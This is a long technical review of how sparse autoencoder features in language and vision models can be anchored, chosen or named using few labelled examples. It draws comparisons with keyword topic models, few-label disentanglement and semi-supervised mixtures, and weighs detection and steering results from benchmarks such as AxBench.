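These shares are rough estimates. If a list includes both "sofa" and "couch", a feature for sofas can receive only one of the names, and the other may count as missing. Many common words also have no visual meaning. But the tool names every feature, however poor the fit, so some concepts counted as present may not have a good feature.

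To fill the gaps, Kulkarni and colleagues score each feature for how well its name fits and how well it steers a model that uses CLIP's output. They delete the lowest-scoring features, freeze the remaining 30,000 or so, and add a slot for each concept on the user's list that those features lack. The final dictionary has 32,169 features, which implies roughly 2,200 slots. Instead of using human labels, they train the slots to match a smaller CLIP model's scores for every missing concept on every training image. They also feed the reconstruction back through the slots' encoder and add a loss that compares the result with the same scores. This is meant to ensure that changing a slot changes the concept in the reconstruction.

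| Group of features | Fit of name | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted features | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Retained features | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New slots | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Final dictionary | 0.244 | 0.261 |

The new slots fit their names best, but they steer less well than the retained features. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that the new slots have the harder concepts, since the SAE had already found the easier ones. Some slots, such as "mansion", steered as intended, but activating "canine" made the model answer "computer".

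Most of the improvement in the final dictionary comes from deleting the weak features, which raises the average fit from 0.154 to 0.238. Adding the slots then raises it only to 0.244, because they make up just 7% of the dictionary. The fit score also comes from a larger CLIP model, which may bias it towards slots trained on a smaller CLIP model's outputs.

### Supervised SAEs: no free features

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, go furthest by labelling the entire code. They wrote 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, combining attributes such as blond hair, a boat or a coffee cup, so they knew which concepts each prompt contained. Each concept has a block of ten numbers, which is the same in every prompt that mentions it and zero in all the others. They train these blocks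 and a decoder that turns them into the generator's internal representation of the prompt. The method uses no encoder or sparsity penalty, because the labels already determine which entries are zero.

Someone can then edit an image by swapping one block for another. El Harzli and colleagues changed hair colour this way, including in combinations that never occurred in training. They inspected more than 50 images and judged the change successful in all of them. Other parts of the image sometimes changed too, and they note that hair colour may be an easy case.

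The basic design has two limitations that the other methods avoid. It gives two prompts with the same listed concepts exactly the same code, so any other difference between them is lost. It also has no encoder, so it can't identify the concepts in a new prompt. El Harzli and colleagues describe how to add an encoder but haven't trained one.

### Labels, coverage and reconstruction

| Method | Chosen concepts | Labels | Free features | Effect on reconstruction |
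| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G-SAE, fine-tuned | 1 or 24 | A few million tokens | Nearly the whole dictionary | Prediction score falls from 0.991 to about 0.98 (one concept) or 0.90 (24) |
| AlignSAE | 6, 20 or 91 | 12,000 questions for six concepts | 10,000 or 100,000 | Not separately measured |
| Concept-bottleneck SAE | About 2,200 | Machine scores for every image | About 30,000 | CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet falls from 74.1% to 73.8% |
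| Supervised SAE | A short list | 1,500 prompts | None | Loses everything that is not on the list |

Comparing reconstruction error at layers 0 and 6 can't isolate the effect of the slots, because both layers had slots and activations in different layers differ in size and complexity. Yang and colleagues nevertheless attribute the higher error at layer 6 to the slots.

The concept-bottleneck SAE covers by far the most concepts and needs little labelling effort, because its labels come from a model that already recognises those concepts. The slots therefore reproduce that model's mistakes. The method also doesn't help with concepts that no available model can recognise, which are the ones for which someone is most likely to have only a few hand-labelled examples.

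### What carries over to a few anchors?

The binding scores don't carry over to anchors computed from a handful of examples, which lack the extensive labels used in these tests. AlignSAE had 2,000 labelled questions per concept in its main test, and G-SAE had labels for every token, including clear examples of what each concept is not. The two FB15K relations with very few entities did worse than the rest, even though thousands of labelled examples of other relations had trained their slots when not to activate. Relations with eight and 11 entities were not clearly worse, but this is too little evidence to set a minimum number of labels.

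The evidence of leakage applies more directly to anchoring with a few labels. If full supervision leaves a concept readable from other features, as it did in G-SAE, a few anchors probably will too. Adding AlignSAE's decorrelation loss to Tang and colleagues' anchor penalty could reduce this leakage without extra labels, because the loss compares only the activations of slots and free features. The loss would have to be weak, since some concepts, such as French and Paris, do occur together and their features should be allowed to correlate.

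The experiment without an unsupervised stage suggests that chosen features can be anchored from the start of training, but that strong supervision at that point can damage the rest of the dictionary. A penalty on 30 features out of 16,384 is much weaker than AlignSAE's losses, so the damage may be smaller. Anchoring a dictionary that has already learned to reconstruct, as G-SAE's fine-tuning does, would reduce the risk further.

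On the VLG-CBM list, 30 anchors could cover at most 30 of the 1,284 missing concepts, so whoever chooses the anchors needs to know which missing concepts matter.

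## How few labels are enough, and when do they mislead?

If each anchor covers only one concept, a person can anchor fewer concepts when each anchor needs more labelled examples. The SAE experiments don't show how few examples are enough, because their anchors came from known directions or from about 1,300 images each. Researchers have worked with small numbers of labels for longer in topic models, image autoencoders and mixture models, and they have also found ways that a few labels can mislead.

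### Keywords for topics

A topic model treats each document as a blend of topics, and each topic as a list of word probabilities. In the standard version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), topics are numbered arbitrarily, and researchers name them after fitting by reading their most probable words. Eshima, Imai and Sasaki (2020) argue in *Keyword Assisted Topic Models* that naming topics afterwards compromises objectivity when the aim is to measure a concept chosen in advance. An ordinary topic model may also merge two themes or split one between several topics. With their model, keyATM, researchers label topics before fitting by giving each one a few keywords. keyATM extends seeded LDA, a 2012 model, by allowing some topics to have no keywords, among other changes.

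To generate a word, keyATM first draws a topic $k$. If that topic has keywords, the word comes from the keyword list with probability $\pi_k$ and from the whole vocabulary otherwise. The total probability of word $v$ is therefore

$$(1-\pi_k)\,\phi_{kv} + \pi_k\,\tilde\phi_{kv},$$

where $\phi_{kv}$ is its probability in the ordinary list and $\tilde\phi_{kv}$ is its probability in the keyword list. Suppose an immigration topic has four equally likely keywords and $\pi_k$ is 0.2. A keyword with an ordinary probability of 0.01 ends up at 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.058, while another word with the same ordinary probability ends up at 0.008. The model learns $\pi_k$ from the data, so the documents influence how much the keywords matter. Topics with different keywords are no longer interchangeable, which makes label switching less likely.

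Eshima and colleagues tested keyATM on 4,421 bills from the US Congress that human coders had sorted into 21 policy topics. They took about 20 keywords per topic from the coders' codebook. For comparison, they fitted the same model without keywords and named its topics to match the human coding as closely as possible. The table shows the five most probable words in four of the topics.

| Topic | With keywords | Without keywords |
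| --- | --- | --- |
| Labor | employee, benefit, individual, rate, compensation | apply, tax, amendment, end, taxable |
| Foreign trade | product, trade, change, agreement, good | air, vessel, airport, transportation, aviation |
| Immigration | security, alien, immigration, homeland, border | alien, attorney, child, crime, immigration |
| Government operations | expense, appropriation, remain, authorize, necessary | congress, house, senate, office, committee |

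The model without keywords had two topics about transport but none about foreign trade. Better naming couldn't fix this, because there was no foreign trade topic to name. With keywords, the model separated immigration from crime, although only 52 of the bills were mainly about immigration. It also classified bills better on most of the topics that Eshima and colleagues highlight, and its results depended less on the random starting point.

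The exception was government operations, the most common topic. Its keywords, such as "capital" and "collection", rarely appeared in the relevant bills, and keyATM classified those bills worse than the model without keywords did. The topic kept the name "Government operations" because the researchers had assigned it beforehand, so someone without the human coding might not have noticed the problem. The same thing happened with a privacy topic in 17,245 Supreme Court opinions.

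Eshima and colleagues applied keyATM to 7,497 Japanese election manifestos with far fewer keywords, 38 for 16 topics. Its estimates of how candidates' priorities changed after the 1994 electoral reform were consistent when the model had five, ten or 15 additional topics without keywords. The estimates differed when it had none, because the 16 chosen topics didn't cover everything in the manifestos. An anchored dictionary needs unanchored features for the same reason.

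The advantage was less consistent when Eshima and colleagues asked workers to judge the topics. The workers saw four sets of words and picked the one that didn't belong, sometimes with the topic's label as a guide. keyATM did better on the bills with or without the label. On the manifestos it did better only when workers saw the label, and on the court opinions there was no clear difference.

In *Anchored Correlation Explanation*, Gallagher, Reing and colleagues (2016) added anchor words to a different kind of topic model, CorEx, which finds topics that explain why words occur together. A strength setting controls how firmly an anchor word belongs to its topic. They anchored five words to one topic at a time and compared each run with an unanchored run from the same random seed. Anchoring helped most with topics that the unanchored model had under-represented, and made little difference to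 those it already represented well. On clinical notes, the $F_1$ score for recognising a condition rose by about 0.1 on average. On news articles about disasters, results improved for some types of disaster and consistently got worse for others.

Choosing these five words took more labelling than their number suggests. Gallagher and colleagues chose them automatically, by measuring which words carried the most information about each label across the labelled documents. A person guessing five good words may do worse. An earlier paper on the method, *Toward Interpretable Topic Discovery via Anchored Correlation Explanation* (2016), notes that anchors have often had mixed effects on the interpretability of traditional topic models.

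### One hundred labelled images

Image autoencoders allow a more direct comparison between using labels during training and using them afterwards. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) used artificial images and photographs of simple objects, for which they knew every factor that varied, such as size, colour and position. They wanted to encode each image as ten numbers, with a separate number for each factor. Locatello had shown earlier that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled images without further assumptions.

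"Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels" tested two ways of using 100 or 1,000 labelled images, where 100 images made up between 0.01% and 0.5% of each data set. The first trained 36 autoencoders without labels and used the labels only to select the best one. The second used 90% of the labels in the training loss, to make each factor's entry in the autoencoder's code match its label, and kept the other 10% to select among 36 such models. The study trained more than 52,000 models in total.

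Locatello and colleagues also degraded the labels. "Coarse" labels had at most five values per factor, "noisy" labels had a 10% chance of being random, and "partial" labels covered only two factors. The table shows how often training with labels beat using them to select a model. The last two columns cover only comparisons where selection used the mutual information gap, which measures how much more one entry reveals about a factor than any other entry does. Each range spans four types of autoencoder.

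| Labels | All comparisons, 100 labels | Against selection by information gap, 100 labels | Against selection by information gap, 1,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 70.5% | 54–65% | 74–75% |
| Coarse | 64.8% | 50–61% | 63–75% |
| Noisy | 67.5% | 50–63% | 64–73% |
| Partial | 50.0% | 34–48% | 47–69% |

Training with labels usually won, but part of its lead with 100 labels came from comparisons in which selection used a less reliable score. The results are win rates, so they don't show how large the improvements were.

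Partial labels are the closest match to anchoring an SAE, where someone labels a few concepts and leaves the rest unlabelled. Training with 100 partial labels had no overall advantage, and it did worse than selection by the information gap more often than it did better. Locatello and colleagues advise labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

The training loss can also depend on information the labels convey by accident, such as the order of their values. The loss treated each factor as a scale, with size 3 between sizes 2 and 4. When Locatello and colleagues scrambled this order, every label still identified its value correctly, but training with 100 labels now outperformed selection by the information gap in only 31–40% of comparisons. A yes-or-no concept has no such order, but an SAE anchor assumes that the concept lies along a single direction, and correct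 labels won't help much if it doesn't.

### When unlabelled data overrule the labels

In Locatello and colleagues' study, an encoder trained only on the labelled images did worse than models that also used unlabelled ones. But *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* (Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo, 2003) shows that adding unlabelled data can also make a classifier worse, because it can increase the classifier's bias when the model's assumptions are wrong.

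Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the examples have a label $c$ and the rest have only the data $x$. In a large sample, maximum likelihood picks the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\lambda\, E[\log p(c, x \mid \theta)] + (1-\lambda)\, E[\log p(x \mid \theta)].$$

The left-hand term is high when the parameters fit the labelled examples, and the right-hand term is high when they describe the unlabelled data. The true parameters maximise both terms if the model is correct. Otherwise, the two terms can have different maxima, and adding unlabelled data moves the estimate towards the right-hand term's maximum.

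For example, suppose each text has two measurements. The first averages +1 for French and −1 for English. The second averages +3 for recipes and −3 for contracts. Both vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, and each language has as many recipes as contracts. Someone fits two normal components of variance 1, one for each language, although each language contains two groups, recipes and contracts.

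| Fit | Component means | Errors in telling French from English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By language | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 16% |
| By subject | (0, 3) and (0, −3) | 50% |

The fit by language has the higher log-likelihood on labelled texts, by an average of 5.0 per text. But the fit by subject does better on unlabelled texts, by about 3.6 per text, because the gap between recipes and contracts is wider than the gap between the languages. If fewer than about 42% of the texts are labelled, the fit by subject has the higher total log-likelihood. The component labelled "French" then contains recipes or contracts in both languages, and it classifies languages no better than chance.

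*The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, by Sinha and Belkin, describes the best-understood case as an identifiable mixture in which each class comes from one pure component. The example does not meet the second condition, but it would if each language had two components.

An SAE is less prone to this failure because it has thousands of features and can represent both language and subject. Its assumptions can still be wrong in other ways, and absorption is one result. The labels' influence also depends on how they enter the loss. In the likelihood above, each labelled text counts once, so a million unlabelled texts will outweigh a hundred labelled ones. Tang and colleagues' anchor penalty has a fixed weight, so adding more tokens doesn't weaken a good anchor or correct a bad one.

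### Five French recipes

The anchors in a small set can all be correct and still point to the wrong concept. Suppose 80% of the available French texts are recipes. If someone picks five at random, the probability that all five are recipes is $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. Those five labels would not show whether the intended concept was French, recipes or French recipes. With 20 random texts, the probability falls to $0.8^{20}$, or about 0.01.

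Texts have many irrelevant properties, so the real risk is higher. If ten independent properties each apply to 80% of the French texts, the chance that five anchors all share at least one of them is 98%. With 20 anchors it is still 11%.

An anchor that is an average can mislead even when the sample isn't unanimous. Suppose French has the direction (1, 0), recipes have the direction (0, 1), and 80% of French texts are recipes. A French recipe then has the activation (1, 1) and any other French text has (1, 0), so the average of a very large random sample of French texts is (1, 0.8). Collecting more labels in the same way makes this average more precise but doesn't bring it closer to (1, 0).

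It can help to subtract the average of contrasting negatives, which are examples without the concept, from the average of the positive examples. The table shows how far the anchor is from the French direction for different choices of examples.

| French examples | Negative examples | Anchor before scaling | Angle from French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five, all recipes | None | (1, 1) | 45° |
| Many, 80% recipes | None | (1, 0.8) | 39° |
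| Half recipes, half other texts | None | (1, 0.5) | 27° |
| Many, 80% recipes | English texts, 2% recipes | (1, 0.78) | 38° |
| Many, 80% recipes | English texts, 80% recipes | (1, 0) | 0° |

If the French examples used to anchor a feature are mostly recipes, random English texts hardly help as negatives, because few of them are recipes. The negatives have to share the irrelevant property as often as the positives do. The simplest way to ensure this is to use pairs, such as the same recipe in French and English. Five good pairs can therefore give a better anchor than a thousand random French texts.

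Diverse positive examples help when nobody knows which property to match. Choosing French texts from recipes, contracts, letters and news reports reduces the weight of each subject in the average, including subjects the labeller hadn't thought about. It won't remove a property that all the texts share, such as being written rather than transcribed from speech.

Random labelling mistakes do less damage than this. If one of five French anchors is actually Spanish, and the Spanish direction is perpendicular to the French one, the average is (0.8, 0.2), which is 14° from the French direction. Two Spanish texts among 20 give an error of about 6°. Two unrelated mistakes among 20 give about 4°, because they point in different directions. Mistakes with a common cause don't average out. For example, if someone finds "French" texts by searching for accented letters, Spanish will keep its share of the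 average however many texts the search returns.

### Pairs and correlated concepts

Experiments on image autoencoders support the case for pairs. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) changed the training images so that two factors, such as an object's size and the angle of view, tended to vary together. Autoencoders trained without labels typically mixed the two, with one entry of the code following the usual combination of size and angle and another following departures from it. Träuble and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a model whose code has independent entries can't fit such data perfectly while keeping the factors separate, so better training would not solve the problem.

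They tried two remedies. In one, they used labels after training to predict size and angle from the two mixed entries, then replaced the entries with the predictions. A score for how entangled the factors were fell from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labelled images, and to 0.15 with either 1,000 or 10,000. Factors that had never been correlated scored about 0.07. This remedy needed labels for both factors, so it would not help someone who had labelled French texts without noticing the recipes. It also failed in some settings, for instance when a factor such as colour had no natural order.

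The other remedy was to train the autoencoder on pairs of images that differed in one factor, without identifying that factor. Many of these models separated the factors perfectly, even when size and angle were strongly correlated in the data.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) extends the use of pairs to language models. Its autoencoder receives the difference between the activations of two texts, such as descriptions of a pink matte frame and a grey metallic one. Whatever the texts share cancels out, so the code only has to represent what changed. Several concepts may change at once, and no one has to label which ones.

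Joshi and colleagues prove that this recovers the directions of the changing concepts, up to order and scale, if the model represents concepts linearly and the pairs are varied enough. Let $S$ be the set of concepts that change in a pair, and $V$ the set of all concepts that ever change. The main condition on variety is that, for every concept $k$ in $V$,

$$\bigcup_{S:\, k \notin S} S = V \setminus \{k\}.$$

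Every concept other than $k$ must change in at least one kind of pair in which $k$ stays the same. If French and recipes always change together, the method can't separate them, no matter how many pairs it receives. The proof also requires that the number of changing concepts not exceed the number of activation dimensions, which is far smaller than the number of features in a large SAE. The order of the directions remains arbitrary, so someone still has to name them.

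*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows why a training penalty can't separate correlated factors by forcing their features to be independent. If two factors are correlated in the training data, their codes can't be both accurate and independent, even when every example has labels for both. The paper proposes penalising only the dependence that remains once the label is known. For AlignSAE's decorrelation loss, this would mean comparing the French slot with the free features separately among French and non-French texts. A Paris feature could then fire more often on French texts without being penalised for that alone.

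### Label counts for a large dictionary

These studies don't establish how many labels an SAE needs, because a keyword is a much more informative label than an activation vector. The word "immigration" means roughly the same thing in every bill, so a single keyword in effect labels all its occurrences. One activation vector contains the concept along with everything else the model represents at that token. Two keywords per topic may therefore be more effective than two labelled passages per concept.

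The label counts from the image codes, the mixtures and the colour autoencoder don't transfer to an SAE with 16,384 features. The image codes had only ten entries, and in most tests the labels covered every factor. The mixtures and the colour autoencoder had at most a few components or dimensions to fix. An SAE with thousands of features has many more ways to fit a handful of labels, including by using several features that respond to parts of the same concept.

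More recent work on images uses far more labels. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trains classifiers that first predict concepts and then use them to choose a class. With concept labels on 10% of the images, concept accuracy was on average 2.44% below that of the best fully supervised method, though the other 90% still had class labels. The method fills in missing concept labels by copying them from the most similar labelled images, which can spread a confounded label as easily as a correct one. Hu and colleagues also report that concept predictions often rely on irrelevant parts of an image, and they add a loss to counter this.

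The confounding calculation still applies because it depends on the sample of labels, not the model. Even if an SAE has a separate feature for recipes, a bad anchor can still pull the French feature towards it, especially if French is rare in the data.

Some of the labels are therefore more useful for checking an anchor than for computing it. If a feature misses 30% of French texts that aren't recipes, testing it on ten of them has a 97% chance of finding at least one miss. Ten English recipes would show whether the feature fires on recipes in general. Both sets have to be chosen to break the pattern in the anchors, because ten more random French texts would include only about two that aren't recipes.

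## Would the same labels work better after training?

Anchoring uses labelled examples and naming by a language model does not, so if anchored features have better names, the labels alone might explain the difference. A fair comparison would use the same labels after training, either to pick the best-fitting feature of an existing SAE or to compute a direction without an SAE.

### Picking a feature with labels

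*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts were names that language models had given to features of public SAEs. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the model under study wrote 72 ordinary responses without it.

The detection score is the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 separately on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

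| Method | Use of the labels | Detection | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature with the matching name | None | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Best-fitting feature | Choose a feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference of means | Compute a direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Train a direction to detect | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Train a direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Word counts | Train a classifier | 0.914 | – |
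| Prompting | None | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The top row is in effect a large test of post-hoc names, because GPT-4o mini wrote the test texts from each feature's own name. Using the labels to choose a feature raised the average AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries often contained a feature that matched a name better than the one originally given that name. Labels can therefore greatly improve detection without retraining. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so vocabulary was enough to tell most of these texts apart. The results may not hold for subtler concepts.

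Labels can also correct a bad description. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified items connected with Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". But labels can mislead too. Someone using only the labels would have named another feature "Obama" because it identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.782, but it responded to strings of numbers.

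### From detection to steering

Choosing a feature with labels improved detection but not steering. One explanation, from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, is that the features that respond to a concept are rarely the ones that make the model produce it. They propose an output score that needs no labels and measures whether amplifying a feature on a neutral prompt makes the words favoured by its decoder direction more likely.

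On Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues kept only the features with an output score of at least 0.1 and got steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. Part of this gain came from rerunning the benchmark, since Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 and 0.387 without any filter. The filter itself raised the scores by 86% and 21%. These averages cover only the features that passed, so the filter doesn't help someone whose concept belongs to a discarded feature.

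The filter doesn't always help. The figures in *From Input to Output* (2026) imply that on one layer of Gemma 2 2B it did about 6% worse than no filter. A different filter, in which a language model reads descriptions of a feature's inputs and effects, did 23% better than no filter. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports gains on three models from selecting features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token.

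All these methods use a feature's effects. Statistics about its activations are a poor substitute. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, the coefficients used to select features were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering with those features, and the effect had the opposite sign for 21% to 50% of the pairs tested.

### Naming features from tagged posts

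Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better steering by naming features from human labels. Their labels were the tags that users attach to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". The procedure has four steps:

1. For each post, compute the share of tokens on which a feature fires, and count the feature as present if the share exceeds a threshold.
2. Score how well the feature's presence matches each tag, using the threshold that gives the best score.
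3. Drop tags that appear on fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

The matching score is a calibrated version of F1,

$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)},$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, a false alarm then counts about ten times as much as a miss.

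Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". Feature A finds 60 of them with five false alarms, and feature B finds 95 with 50 false alarms. B has a slightly higher ordinary F1 (0.78 to 0.73), but A has a higher calibrated score (0.57 to 0.27). Matching names to features by the calibrated score therefore favours features that rarely fire on the wrong posts, even if they miss many of the right ones.

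Jørgensen and Hansen then steered Gemma 2 9B with the selected features. On several forums, the overall scores were about 0.6, matching those Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the features scored nearly as well on including the concept. The remaining gap must therefore come mostly from following instructions and writing fluently, which fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of feature steering as "controlled damage".

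Removing the output score from the procedure made little difference. This is surprising because in AxBench a feature chosen with labels steered no better than one with a matching name. One likely reason is that Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags that some feature matched well, while Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept on their list. Jørgensen and Hansen also used different layers and simpler concepts, and tuned the steering strength on 15 instructions per feature instead of five. They could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same method.

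The number of labels may also matter. Ordinary F1 gave poor results at first but did well later, and Jørgensen and Hansen suspect this was because they had raised the minimum number of posts per tag from 20 to 50. If they are right, F1 would be less reliable with 20 labelled examples than with 50.

### Leaving out the dictionary

An anchor computed with contrasting negatives is the same vector as the difference of means, which is the average of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones. If the anchor penalty is too strong for training to move the feature, the feature ranks texts exactly as this vector does, wherever it fires. Anchoring can therefore improve detection only if training moves the feature to a better direction.

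In AxBench, the difference of means detected concepts slightly better than the best-fitting feature and also steered better. The linear probe matched the difference of means at detection but steered worse than both it and the feature. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, was the only single direction that came near fine-tuning, because its training also rewards the model for producing the positive responses. They tested ReFT-r1 on ten concepts with as few as three positive and three negative examples. At the earlier layers, scores rose with more examples and then levelled off.

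Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether an SAE helps when labels are scarce or wrong. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token. For the SAE version, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

They then simulated a researcher who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data, and measured how the test AUC changed when the options included SAE classifiers.

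| Condition | Range tested | Average effect of the SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plentiful, balanced labels | Up to 1,024 examples | Slight loss |
| Scarce labels | 2 to 1,024 examples | No gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | No gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% flipped | No gain (direct comparison with logistic regression) |

With very few examples, several methods often had perfect validation scores. Kantamneni and colleagues broke these ties in favour of the SAE, but using it still brought no gain on average. This result matters for anchoring because it goes against the hope that a dictionary learned from unlabelled text makes a few labels more useful.

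One case suggests that choosing a feature after training can help when labels are systematically wrong. In a data set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature that fires on ungrammatical text matched the vote more often than a classifier trained directly on the activations. The SAE had learned this feature's direction without the labels, so labelling mistakes could affect which feature was chosen but not its direction, whereas they do change an anchor or a difference of means. But all the methods were about equally accurate on the full set of corrected labels, so this is weak evidence for choosing features.

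Features also did worse when the test texts differed from the labelled ones. One feature identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French. The feature didn't fire on the French phrase, so its name should have specified that the phrase was in English.

A probe trained on a few positive examples can work better when it is also given many negatives. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using one to ten positive examples. Using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty), rather than only as many as there were positives, raised the AUC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared.

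If a concept is rare, random unlabelled texts can serve as negatives, so a person can use nearly all the labels for positives. This doesn't solve the problem of positives that share an irrelevant property. When probes trained on spam emails were tested on text messages, which contain a different kind of spam, the extra negatives raised the AUC by only 0.012 and made the probes miss more spam when false alarms were strictly limited.

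A single anchored feature would be a poor fit for a concept with many values, such as animals, countries or years. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on such concepts, including SAE features chosen with labels. Subspaces of several dimensions that don't have to pass through the origin steered more reliably than single directions and covered more of each concept's values. Much of the benefit came from placing the subspace at the average of the positive examples. No method consistently beat prompting.

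### Known and unknown concepts

In their position paper, Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are still useful despite these results. In all the tests where SAEs lost, the researchers knew the concept in advance and wanted to detect it or steer with it. But SAEs have done well at finding concepts that nobody had specified. For example, researchers have used them to discover which properties of a headline predict how many readers engage with it. They have also found that a language model writing a rhyming couplet represents "rabbit", the last word of the second line, before it starts that line.

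Unreliable features can also be useful for discovery. If a feature leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protest attract readers, the researcher can label headlines for protest and test the idea without the feature. The test is sound even if the feature misses half the protest headlines. Detection and steering rely on the feature itself, so the same failure directly harms the result.

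By this argument, anchoring uses an SAE for the task it does worst, because an anchored concept is always a known one. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor detection results to the SAE's reconstruction containing less information than the original activation. This explanation is less convincing when labels are scarce. A probe trained on 20 examples can't use most of the information in an activation anyway, and could learn more easily from a representation with less information but a better structure. The experiments with scarce labels are stronger evidence because they tested this possibility and showed no average gain. However, they used ordinary SAEs, and Peng and colleagues don't rule out that better methods will make SAEs useful for known concepts too.

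Anchoring would make more sense for someone who wants to measure one known concept and discover others around it, as keyATM does by combining keyword topics with free topics. But that person could keep an ordinary SAE for discovery and store a separate direction for the known concept. Anchoring is worth the retraining only if it offers something this combination lacks.

### What could anchoring add?

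One possible benefit is joint decomposition, in which the SAE separates the concept from others that overlap with it. Suppose the direction for French is (1, 0) and the direction for recipes is (0.5, 0.87), 60° away. The table compares two sets of encoder weights for the French feature.

| Text | Activation | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (1, −0.58) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French letter | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
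| French recipe | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5 | 1 |
| English recipe | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0 |

Weights of (1, 0), which equal the French direction, give English recipes a positive score. Weights of (1, −0.58) cancel the recipes' contribution to the score and leave only French. An SAE could learn such weights from unlabelled text. A linear probe could also learn them if its labelled examples included recipes and other texts in both languages, but the difference of means would stay at (1, 0).

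Tang and colleagues' penalty works against this benefit because it pulls both the encoder weights and the decoder direction towards the anchor. The encoder weights (1, −0.58) are a squared distance of 0.33 from the anchor. Penalising only the decoder direction would let the encoder cancel recipes, but it would also remove some of the protection against absorption, because absorption relies on similar encoder weights.

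The evidence for this benefit comes mainly from full supervision. When Yang and colleagues removed the loss that separates AlignSAE's slots from its free features, steering almost stopped working. With a few anchors, the free features improved slightly on the artificial benchmark, but Tang and colleagues' tests don't show that anchoring a concept in a language model separates it better from its neighbours.

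The other possible benefit is a fixed position, so that the French feature would be at position 1 every time someone retrains the SAE. Fraser and Wielopolski demonstrated this for red in 60 small autoencoders. A fixed position has little value unless the feature also responds to the same texts after retraining with another seed, and Tang and colleagues' results don't show whether anchored SAE features do.

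A separate direction is also unaffected by retraining the SAE, because it depends only on the language model and the labels. Someone who used labels to choose a feature can use them again to choose one from the new dictionary. Dictionaries may also become more consistent without labels. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents a dictionary-learning method whose dictionaries agree better across seeds. It does about as well as the strongest SAEs on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, using only one or five features per task.

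### One budget of 20 labels

Suppose someone has ten French texts and their English translations, which makes 20 labelled examples. To keep the arithmetic simple, each text has one activation vector.

To choose a feature, the researcher looks for one that is more active on all ten French texts than on any of the ten English ones. A feature unrelated to French has a 1 in 184,756 chance of passing this test, ignoring ties. A dictionary of 16,384 features should therefore contain about 0.09 accidental matches on average, and one of 131,072 features about 0.7. With only five texts in each language, the chance rises to 1 in 252, and the smaller dictionary should contain about 65 accidental matches. Twenty labels are therefore roughly enough to pick out a good French feature, if there is one.

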